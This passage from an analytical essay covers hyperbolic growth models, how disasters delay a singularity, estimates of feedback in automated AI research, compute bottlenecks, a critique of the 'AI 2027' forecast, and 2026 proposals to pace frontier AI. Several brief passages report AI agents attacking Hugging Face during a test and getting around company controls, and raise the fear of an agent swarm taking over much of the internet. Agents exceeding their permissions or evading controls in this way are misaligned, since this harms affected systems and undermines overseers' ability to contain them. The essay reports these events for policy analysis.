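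- In "The Golden Age", population declines peacefully and everyone comes to live well. Over thousands of years, both numbers and technology then rise a little.
- In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation falls and recovers again and again, because nature is unstable and technology can be terribly destructive.

He found the cycles of disaster much more plausible than the golden age, but admitted that almost nothing is known about how deep or long they would be. He was also sceptical of some of the best-known claims about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. These scenarios have no probabilities attached and are possibilities rather than forecasts.

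### Disasters that delay growth and disasters that end it

Even the Black Death makes "barely a nick" on Vinge's graph, because under the equations a disaster only delays the critical date. If a disaster leaves a fraction f of the quantity and growth then resumes under the same equation, the time left until the critical date is multiplied by f^(−(p−1)). With p = 2, losing half the quantity doubles the time left.

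The world population figures that Roodman uses fall from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400, a drop of about 3 percent, though Europe lost a far larger share of its people. On von Foerster's curve, the singularity was then nearly 700 years away, and a loss of 3 percent postpones it by about 20 years. The same proportional loss ten years before the singularity would postpone it by less than four months.

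The next table applies the formula to Roodman's preferred estimate, with p = 1.55 and 28 years to go in 2019.

| Share of world output lost | Years until the critical date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| none | 28 | none |
| 50 percent | 41 | 13 years |
| 90 percent | 99 | 71 years |
| 99 percent | about 350 | about 325 years |

These delays are correct only if an economy shrunk by a catastrophe grows like an earlier one of the same size. It might recover faster because books, machines and skills survive, as they did in Germany and Japan after 1945, or more slowly if trade and government have broken down.

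If the equation also includes wear and tear, a large enough loss can cause a permanent decline instead of a delay. Roodman ran his model with fixed resources from two nearly identical Stone Age starting points, with technology, capital and skills at 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. Growth in the first economy exploded around 1800, while the second sank into a poverty trap.

In his fit to world output, this threshold is $69 million a year in 1990 dollars, about what 170,000 people would produce at subsistence level. Present output is about a million times higher. Taken literally, the fit implies that growth would eventually return after almost any disaster that left a few hundred thousand survivors. The threshold is very uncertain, though, with a standard error of $425 million. The equation behind it also represents the economy only by its size, so it does not distinguish between farmers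 with seeds and tools and city dwellers without food.

Repeated disasters can prevent the singularity, which a single one can't, but only if they come often enough. With p = 2, suppose a disaster halves the population every 50 years. If the critical date is more than 100 years away after one of these disasters, the population can't double before the next, and it dwindles. If the date is less than 100 years away, the population more than doubles between disasters, and the singularity still arrives. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions don't become more frequent as the economy grows, so accelerating growth eventually more than makes up for the losses they cause.

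Disasters that growth itself causes can damp it, because they become more frequent as growth speeds up. If every doubling beyond a certain size sets off a war or an ecological crisis that halves the population, the population will cycle around that size indefinitely. Nuclear war belongs at least partly in this group, since only an advanced economy can build the weapons. Vinge asked how close technology was to giving "irritable individuals" the power to kill everyone. Epidemics are a mixed case because they are older than cities but spread through crowding and travel, and biotechnology could make them worse.

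Roodman thinks the most likely causes of a large setback are man-made, such as climate change, nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic, because they could act within decades rather than over geological time. But the danger doesn't necessarily rise in proportion to output, because richer countries can also afford vaccines, early warning and stronger buildings. Whether growth makes disasters more or less likely overall is an open question that can't be answered from the fitted curves.

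Only extinction would certainly end the feedback for good. The astronomer Fred Hoyle argued in 1964 that depletion would make the loss of industrial civilisation permanent too, because survivors could not rebuild it without the easily reached coal, oil and rich ores it had already used up. But much of the metal would remain in ruined cities, where it is easier to collect than ore. Fuel would be harder to replace, since burnt coal is gone and wood and water power supply far less energy.

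One of the most serious unknowns, according to Vinge, is whether humanity could fully recover from a disaster that destroyed industry everywhere. Humanity has had only one history, and no such disaster has happened in it yet. Vinge proposed self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth, which could survive a disaster here. Over centuries they would also have separate histories and could learn from one another's mistakes.

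## Bottlenecks and forecasts of runaway AI progress

World population stopped growing hyperbolically once people no longer used extra output to have more children. Artificial intelligence could restore this feedback loop in a different way. If machines can do research, a company can add researchers by buying chips, and better software lets the same chips run more of them. The number of researchers would then no longer depend on birth rates.

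The amount of research labor could also jump suddenly, because training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that a company able to train a leading model could use the same chips to run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expected this number to reach millions within a few years. The first copies able to do research might be slow, though. If each needed thousands of seconds to do one second of an expert's thinking, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

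Eth and Davidson thought that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and that fully automated research might cut the doubling time to a month or two. Whether progress would then keep getting faster depends on how quickly research gets harder.

### The research equation

Most economic models of this question start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

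Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers help. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−β), so growth slows as technology improves if β is positive.

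Ord shows what changes when AI does the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and C the computing power available to run it. Doubling either one doubles the number of AI researchers, so L = CA, and

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C is fixed, this is the standard equation for growth with feedback, with an exponent p of 1 + λ − β. Efficiency reaches infinity in finite time if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, p is 1.2, and software that initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every six months would reach its critical date in 3.6 years.

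A model that narrowly misses the condition can still predict rapid growth. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, efficiency rises only as the fifth power of time while computing power, C, is fixed. But if companies keep increasing C at a steady percentage rate, efficiency eventually grows exponentially at three times that rate, with no critical date.

The equation describes a growing workforce of equally able researchers, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something like a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors cleverer.

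### Estimates of the feedback

The exponents λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio can be estimated from past growth. In the equation, if technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, β times the growth rate of technology equals λ times the growth rate of research effort. The ratio λ/β is therefore the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort. Eth and Davidson call this ratio r, and software progress accelerates by itself if r is above 1.

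In the simplest example, the first doubling of efficiency takes two months, and each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next one takes only 75 percent as long, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. If each doubling required three times as much research as the last, each would take 50 percent longer than the one before, and progress would steadily slow.

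The research group Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software. Its central estimate for computer vision was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. The table applies the computer vision range to AI research, assuming that the first doubling takes one month, computing power is fixed and λ is 1.

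| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 percent longer | Six doublings in the first year |
| 1 | the same | Twelve doublings in the first year |
| 1.4 | 18 percent shorter | Infinite after 5.6 months |
| 2.4 | 33 percent shorter | Infinite after 3 months |

The margin of error for one field thus includes both a steady slowdown and a singularity within three months. A λ below 1 would make these changes take longer but would not move the threshold.

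Eth and Davidson raised the range to between 1 and 4, because measures of training efficiency leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed computing power. Both adjustments are largely guesswork. In "How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?" (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and assumed software would eventually reach a limit. They gave about a 60 percent chance that full automation would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

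The main weakness of Epoch's figures is that they count researchers as the only input. Computing power was also growing quickly in those years and may explain much of the progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight coauthors, uses a broader measure of research effort that includes computing. They assume that this effort and the efficiency of algorithms both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of about 1, at the threshold.

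### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence for diminishing returns comes from "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from the early 1970s. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971, which means the productivity of chip research fell by nearly 7 percent a year over that period.

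For chips, this result points toward an intelligence explosion, though people often cite it as evidence against one. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes r about 5. Ideas became much harder to find, but chips improved far faster than the difficulty grew.

Solomonoff's model, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve, reaches a singularity in four years, but it leaves out this rising difficulty. If r is 5, each doubling needs 15 percent more research than the last but has twice as many researchers, so it takes 57 percent as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the singularity comes after 4.7 years, only about eight months later than in his model.

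Bloom and his coauthors found that research effort across the American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting increase in productivity growth. Their estimates imply an r of only about a third for the economy as a whole. If AI software behaved like the average industry, any acceleration from automated research would quickly die out. The record since 2012 suggests that it behaves more like chips, but that record is short and covers a period of rapidly growing investment.

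Diminishing returns also don't prevent progress from speeding up in calendar time. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that each improvement can take more work than the last and still arrive sooner after it, if enough contributors work in parallel and share their results. But parallel work has limits, which λ represents. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that these limits could delay a singularity even after machines do all the research.

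### Tasks that resist automation

Automating most of research is very different from automating all of it. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2017) that when tasks can't replace one another, growth depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve.

Suppose a research project takes ten days of work, five for writing code and five for deciding what to test. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 days, and research speeds up by a factor of 1.8. If coding becomes a hundred times as fast, the factor is 1.98. Even instant coding could only double the speed, because deciding what to test would still take five days of work.

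Automating more tasks raises this limit. Research can go ten times as fast if people still have to do 10 percent of the original work, and a hundred times as fast if they have to do 1 percent. If companies automate half of the remaining human work every year, the speed of research doubles every year, which is exponential growth. A singularity requires the human share to reach zero or shrink at an ever faster rate.

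The same thing can happen inside the software. Cunningham and his coauthors consider an AI system whose cost comes from two processes, where AI can improve only one of them. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂.

When A₁ and A₂ are equal, improving A₂ by 1 percent raises overall efficiency by 0.5 percent. Once A₂ is ten times A₁, the same improvement adds only 0.09 percent. The feedback loop therefore weakens as A₂ grows, and the acceleration is temporary. Some parts also have limited room for improvement. If the routines that carry out calculations on a chip already use half of its capacity, better programming can at most double their speed.

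Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Agents already make improvements without human help, but mostly easy ones. A measured burst of progress may therefore show how much low-hanging fruit there was, but little about later progress.

The strength of this argument depends on whether any research task will stay beyond AI systems. The task usually suggested is judging which ideas are worth pursuing, often called taste. The evidence that Cunningham and his coauthors review is mixed. In one study, experts rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. In another, AI systems attempting whole projects showed weaknesses in both taste and execution. If AI systems eventually do every task as well as people, this bottleneck will disappear, but the need for computers will remain.

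### Experiments, training runs and chips

AI researchers test most ideas by training models, which takes computing power. By one estimate, OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its products. Without more computers, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on how easily extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If it is above 1, one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. For example, suppose researchers and computing power have equal weight, and the number of researchers grows 1,000-fold while computing power stays fixed. Effective research then rises 266-fold if the elasticity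 is 2, but doesn't quite double if it is 0.5.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity from how the mix of staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as computing got cheaper relative to wages. Their estimate was about 2.6 when they measured computing power directly, which would allow an intelligence explosion. Measuring computing power relative to the size of the leading models at the time gave an estimate close to zero, which would rule one out.

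The two versions define an experiment differently. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, growth in computing power has let them run many more experiments. If they have to test ideas at full scale, most of that growth has gone into making each experiment bigger. The data cover only four companies over ten years, which is too little to decide between the two versions.

Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could get around the shortage of computing power. More efficient software lets each experiment use less of it, and with abundant labour, researchers could design experiments better, catch mistakes before running them and stop each run as soon as the answer is clear. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, so small tests can sometimes replace large ones.

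But some improvements may work only at large scale. According to one estimate quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, the efficiency of the initial phase of training has improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year for the largest models and only 1.5 for small ones. In their extreme example, capability equals training computing power T multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or T, whichever is smaller. With T fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, and raising it further has no effect. They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the gap between large and small models. Companies expected to have more and more computing power, so they may have looked mainly for algorithms that would exploit it. They might have found different ones if their computing power had been fixed.

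Training also takes time, often months for a leading model. Eth and Davidson reply that companies can use efficiency gains to shorten training. After a 30-fold improvement, they could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time. If the first run took two months and each later run took a third as long as the one before, all the runs together would take three months. But if training can't be shortened below some minimum, Ord's theorem rules out a singularity.

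New chips take the longest. The world's computing capacity for AI has been doubling about every seven months, which is very fast for physical equipment. But if software were doubling every few days, the supply of chips would be practically fixed.

### A singularity hidden in a forecast

Some forecasters extend a trend and adjust it for acceleration, rather than writing down an equation with a feedback exponent. The adjustment can contain a singularity that is easy to overlook.

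A common measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. Suppose the horizon is one hour today, the next doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / 0.1 = 40 months.

The next table shows how much depends on that 10 percent.

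| Each doubling shorter by | About 1,000 hours | About a million hours | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 40 months | 80 months | never |
| 5 percent | 32 months | 51 months | 80 months |
| 10 percent | 26 months | 35 months | 40 months |
| 15 percent | 21 months | 26 months | 27 months |

A year of data could hardly distinguish the exponential trend from one in which each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last. Three doublings take 12 months in the first case and 10.8 months in the second.

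A curve of this kind appeared in the forecasts behind "AI 2027" (2025), a widely read scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI research runs away within a few years. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built the timelines model and gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. In a long critique published in June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal objected that Lifland and Jurkovic had given little justification for this curve, that it fitted past data poorly, and that it made the forecast almost independent of how capable AI systems were at the start.

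The last objection is that a forecast with shrinking doubling times depends mostly on the rate of shrinkage and barely on the starting point. If today's horizon were one second instead of one hour, a 3,600-fold difference, an exponential trend would reach 1,000 hours about four years later. On the curve with shrinking doubling times, the delay would be only ten months, because all the doublings must fit into the same 40 months.

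Lifland accepted some criticisms and revised the model but defended the general shape of the curve. He argued that someone who can manage a year-long project needs few new skills for a two-year one, so later doublings should come more easily. An AI system that did at least as well as skilled people on tasks of every length would also have an infinite horizon by definition.

This is a good defence of the infinity, because the horizon compares machines with people and can become infinite without anything physical doing so, just as the ratio of two finite numbers becomes infinite when the second reaches zero. The usual argument that the model must fail before its critical date therefore doesn't apply to this measure. But the defence doesn't support the date itself, which still follows from an assumed 10 percent. The forecasters' December 2025 model put full automation of coding about three years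 later than their old one had, mainly because it assumed that partial automation would speed up research less. In April 2026, they moved their dates earlier.

### Signs in the wider economy

In "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in national statistics. In his model, computers and software keep getting cheaper, and companies can easily substitute them for workers. Information technology then makes up a growing share of all capital, capital receives a growing share of income, and productivity growth speeds up.

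Most of his tests came out negative, including the one for faster productivity growth. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital had risen, as the model predicted, but so slowly that the takeoff would be roughly a century away if the trends continued.

His data predate the present generation of AI, so they provide little evidence about it. An acceleration would probably also appear late in national statistics. Cunningham and his coauthors think AI may first improve faster in narrow areas where computers can check the results, such as optimising algorithms, while improving much less at most paid work. Research inside AI companies could then accelerate for some time before the effect appeared in economic output.

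### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

Cunningham and his coauthors tried to determine whether that acceleration has begun. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. A threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For progress to sustain its own acceleration, a seven-point gain must more than triple research effort, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

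To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is well below the 15 percent threshold. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain.

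The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably much too high. In a 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. In a wider METR survey in 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even if engineers do work four times as fast, research effort rises less than fourfold, because experiments still need computers.

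Other considerations make the result less reassuring. An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If AI had contributed nothing over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain over the last eight, the recent figure would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and one of the listed estimates is tenfold. With that estimate and the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the average gain of 9 percent per point would exceed it.

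In a note for METR (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find none of the evidence for particular bottlenecks overwhelming, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They also point out that people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any help AI gives to AI research, growth that accelerates by itself, or research without people. A company can therefore truthfully announce that recursive self-improvement has started without claiming that progress is running away.

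The companies' own figures show that their researchers use AI far more than they did a year ago:

- Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code its engineers add each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026.
- Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude's were better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025.
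- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.
- A chart from OpenAI, described by Willison (2026), shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

All four figures are self-reported, and none measures the speed of AI progress. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and the two OpenAI figures measure research effort, not results. If effort has grown this fast but algorithms are improving no faster than before, the return to effort must have fallen, which would make a runaway less likely. Outsiders can't check this because the companies don't publish how much they spend on each part of their research or how quickly their algorithms improve.

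Forecasts also differ widely. In an August 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median 20 percent chance that growth in effective computing power, which combines computers and algorithms, would triple by 2029. People with strong forecasting records gave a median of 8 percent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, since a system could build its successor without successors arriving any faster.

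### Limits that come late

Every bottleneck described here would keep AI capability finite, but some might take effect only after capability has risen enormously. Ord points out that a hyperbola may fit growth for only a short time and still cover a very large range of capability.

If r is 1.4 and the first doubling takes one month, the critical date comes after 5.6 months. If software could improve only a thousandfold on fixed hardware, it would reach that limit after 4.8 months, about three weeks before the critical date. If it could improve only tenfold, it would reach the limit in less than three months.

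Nobody knows how far AI can improve beyond human level. Eth and Davidson expect a lot of room for improvement, because humans were merely the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, and because AI systems still need far more computation to learn than a human brain does. This gap in computation suggests that today's methods are inefficient, but it doesn't show how much more efficient researchers can make them, or how quickly.

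Progress could be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. In another of Eth and Davidson's examples, r is 0.7, the first doubling takes a month, and each later doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before. Software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months. They reckon this roughly matches the current pace of improvement in leading AI systems, which also benefit from better chips and rising investment, and it would start from systems that can already do all of AI research.

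## Regulation and deliberate slowing

People could also slow AI progress on purpose, much as von Foerster's "peoplo-stat" was meant to hold down births. A shortage of chips slows research automatically, but regulators have to notice the growth, agree on a response and put it into force, and the growth continues in the meantime.

### What a delay costs

Suppose that a regulator needs a time D to act, and starts when a time T remains until the critical date. Under hyperbolic growth, the quantity rises during the delay by a factor of

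[T / (T − D)]^(1/(p−1)).

With p = 2 the factor is T / (T − D), so the quantity doubles each time half the remaining time passes. Under exponential growth the factor is e^(gD), which is the same at every date. The table uses a one-year delay and two quantities that both start out growing at 10 percent a year.

| Years left when the regulator starts | Rise during the delay, p = 2 | Rise during the delay, exponential |
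|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11-fold | 1.11-fold |
| 5 | 1.25-fold | 1.11-fold |
| 2 | 2-fold | 1.11-fold |
| 1.5 | 3-fold | 1.11-fold |
| 1.1 | 11-fold | 1.11-fold |
| 1 | infinite | 1.11-fold |

A regulator who starts with one year left is too late. Something else would then have to stop the growth, perhaps at a level far above the one the regulator wanted to hold.

Regulators can also use the growth rate, g, to judge whether they still have time to act, without first estimating the critical date. That date is 1/((p−1)g) away, so a regulator with a delay of D is too late once g reaches 1/((p−1)D). For a delay of one year, this threshold is 100 percent a year if p is 2. The threshold is much higher when feedback is weaker. If p is 1.2, as in the earlier example of AI research, it is 500 percent a year, a doubling about every seven weeks.

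Noticing the acceleration also takes time. If the data are too noisy to distinguish a hyperbola with p = 2 from an exponential until the two differ by 10 percent, three-eighths of the remaining time will have passed. With four years left, the regulator notices after a year and a half and acts a year later, when the quantity is 2.7 times its starting size. With two years left and the same one-year delay before acting, the quantity is eight times its starting size.

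Legislation usually takes far longer than a year. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's tree-like creature who needs a whole day to say hello.

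Governments can move much faster with powers they already have. In June 2026, the White House used export controls to shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They stayed suspended for several weeks, according to Fortune (2026), and officials also made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Acting so quickly left little time for analysis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* that the White House acted because Fable could find security flaws when asked to fix code, and that two other models easily found the same flaws. The order also restricted only the use of finished models, not the development of new ones.

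### Kinds of limit

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early case for stopping the development of some technologies in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000). He feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would produce things that copy themselves, so the damage from a single accident or attack could multiply. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up some lines of research altogether. One precedent he cited was the American decision in 1969 to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries.

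Ord lists milder restrictions on AI systems that improve AI, which could come from laws, industry standards or company policies. He doesn't assess them, but the growth equations show roughly what each would do. The table also includes limits on computing power, which Jafari and colleagues discuss as caps on electricity and throughput.

| Measure | Effect on growth | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
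| Careful monitoring | Shortens the delay before anyone acts | Anything, if nobody acts |
| Meaningful human control | Sets a minimum generation time, if people must approve each step | Fast exponential growth |
| Speed limit on monthly capability gains | Caps the growth rate | Exponential growth at the cap |
| Enforced pause at a set capability | Stops growth until developers meet a condition | A return to the old curve afterwards |
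| Limit on computing power | Slows research | A singularity through better software |
| Ban on some kinds of self-improvement | Removes part of the feedback | Growth through the rest |

A limit on computing power is the easiest to enforce, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, but it may not slow growth enough. In the earlier example with λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, AI software reached its critical date in 3.6 years on fixed hardware. With half the hardware, it would take 5.9 years.

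A speed limit of 10 percent a month means little until regulators choose a scale for measuring progress. For example, a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds only about seven points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The difficulty with pauses is deciding where to set the threshold. Suppose p is 2, regulators need a year to act, and growth would be 300 percent a year when capability reached the level they want to stay below. They would have to start acting when capability was at a quarter of that level. Agreeing on the rule in advance helps, because no one then has to argue about the response after the warning.

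Some politicians want outright bans. Congressman Ro Khanna called for a ban on self-improving AI in September 2026, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar have a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, as Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a prohibition that could end once scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe and the public strongly supports it.

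### What companies and governments did in 2026

Most of the measures of 2026 set conditions for safety or the release of models. Few of them limited the speed of development.

| Measure | Binding | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Claude models, June | Yes | Use of finished models |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | No | Nothing yet |
| OpenAI's training pauses, August and September | Self-imposed | Speed, for a time |
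| White House accord, September | No | Safety conditions |
| US–China dialogue, September | No | Nothing yet |
| Anthropic's delays and waiting period, November | Self-imposed | Speed, slightly |
| California, New York and EU laws | Yes | Safety conditions |

In the July letter, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

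Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

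OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face attack. In September it paused training of its latest models when agents again got around its controls, and said it would resume once it had better safeguards. By late November it had released two new models.

The White House accord commits six technology companies to internal controls and outside auditors, but has no legal force. The United States and China agreed to talk about AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. This could help each country notice problems sooner, which matters for control, but neither promised to slow down.

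The binding laws on AI don't limit how fast it can be developed. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. The EU requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but developers may still train models above that threshold.

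In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improvement. One option is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. Another proposal would stop companies from advancing their models further until they met set safety conditions. But he called a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable".

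Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved staff to security work, where they found and fixed over 18,000 problems.

A waiting period sets a minimum generation time for any loop that runs through new models, and so rules out a singularity in that loop, but progress could still be fast. If each generation doubled capability and everything else were instantaneous, a 90-day wait would allow four generations a year and a 16-fold gain. A 60-day wait would allow six generations and a 64-fold gain, and a 14-day wait 26 generations and a 67-million-fold gain. Training a leading model currently takes months, so two more weeks make little difference. If a full cycle took four months,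 a 14-day wait would lengthen it by at most 12 percent, and a 60-to-90-day wait by 50 to 75 percent. Researchers could also keep improving the software around older models, which a rule about new models wouldn't cover.

Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models to let safety measures catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't weaken the feedback if the company keeps using the models in its own research. Elon Musk similarly said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Anthropic's decision to delay full internal use of one model affects the speed of research more directly.

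### Rivals who do not slow down

The most common objection is that a company that slows alone falls behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this problem to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Anthropic had acted on this reasoning in February, when it dropped an unconditional pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

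Accelerating growth makes the dilemma worse. If two companies follow the same hyperbola with p = 2, one six months behind the other, the leader is 10 percent ahead when it is five years from its critical date and 100 percent ahead when it is six months away. So the longer companies wait to agree to slow down, the greater the disadvantage of slowing down. Ord similarly argues that self-improvement could widen the gap between a leader and a close rival until the winner takes all.

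The events of 2026 partly support the objection. Altman promised almost immediately to match the commitment to outside evaluators, which is the kind of imitation Amodei hopes for in a "race to the top". But evaluators cost little compared with lost sales, and in November, OpenAI and Google released new models while Anthropic was delaying its next one, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

A law could bind all the companies in a country at once. Competitors who agree among themselves to hold back their products may break antitrust law, and a new law could also remove that obstacle. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic regulation might be a good place to start, before any international agreement.

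Amodei proposes keeping advanced chips and chip-making equipment out of China so that the United States can slow down without losing its lead, as The Indian Express explains in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. However, these controls make an agreement with China harder to reach. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to curb China's development, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. President Trump also rejected a slowdown, arguing that whoever wins in AI wins overall. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes. If so, the United States could pause alone for a short time without losing its lead, but not indefinitely.

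### Checking that others have slowed

Agreements are unlikely to last unless each party can check that the others are complying. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which Joy cites as a precedent, had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing it.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a perplexity score and not go below it until they have better ways to monitor AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so lower scores are better. On OpenAI's own test data, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that Pachocki expects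 further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be.

This would limit capability more directly than a cap on computing power, which doesn't account for gains in efficiency. A METR employee made this argument in comments quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

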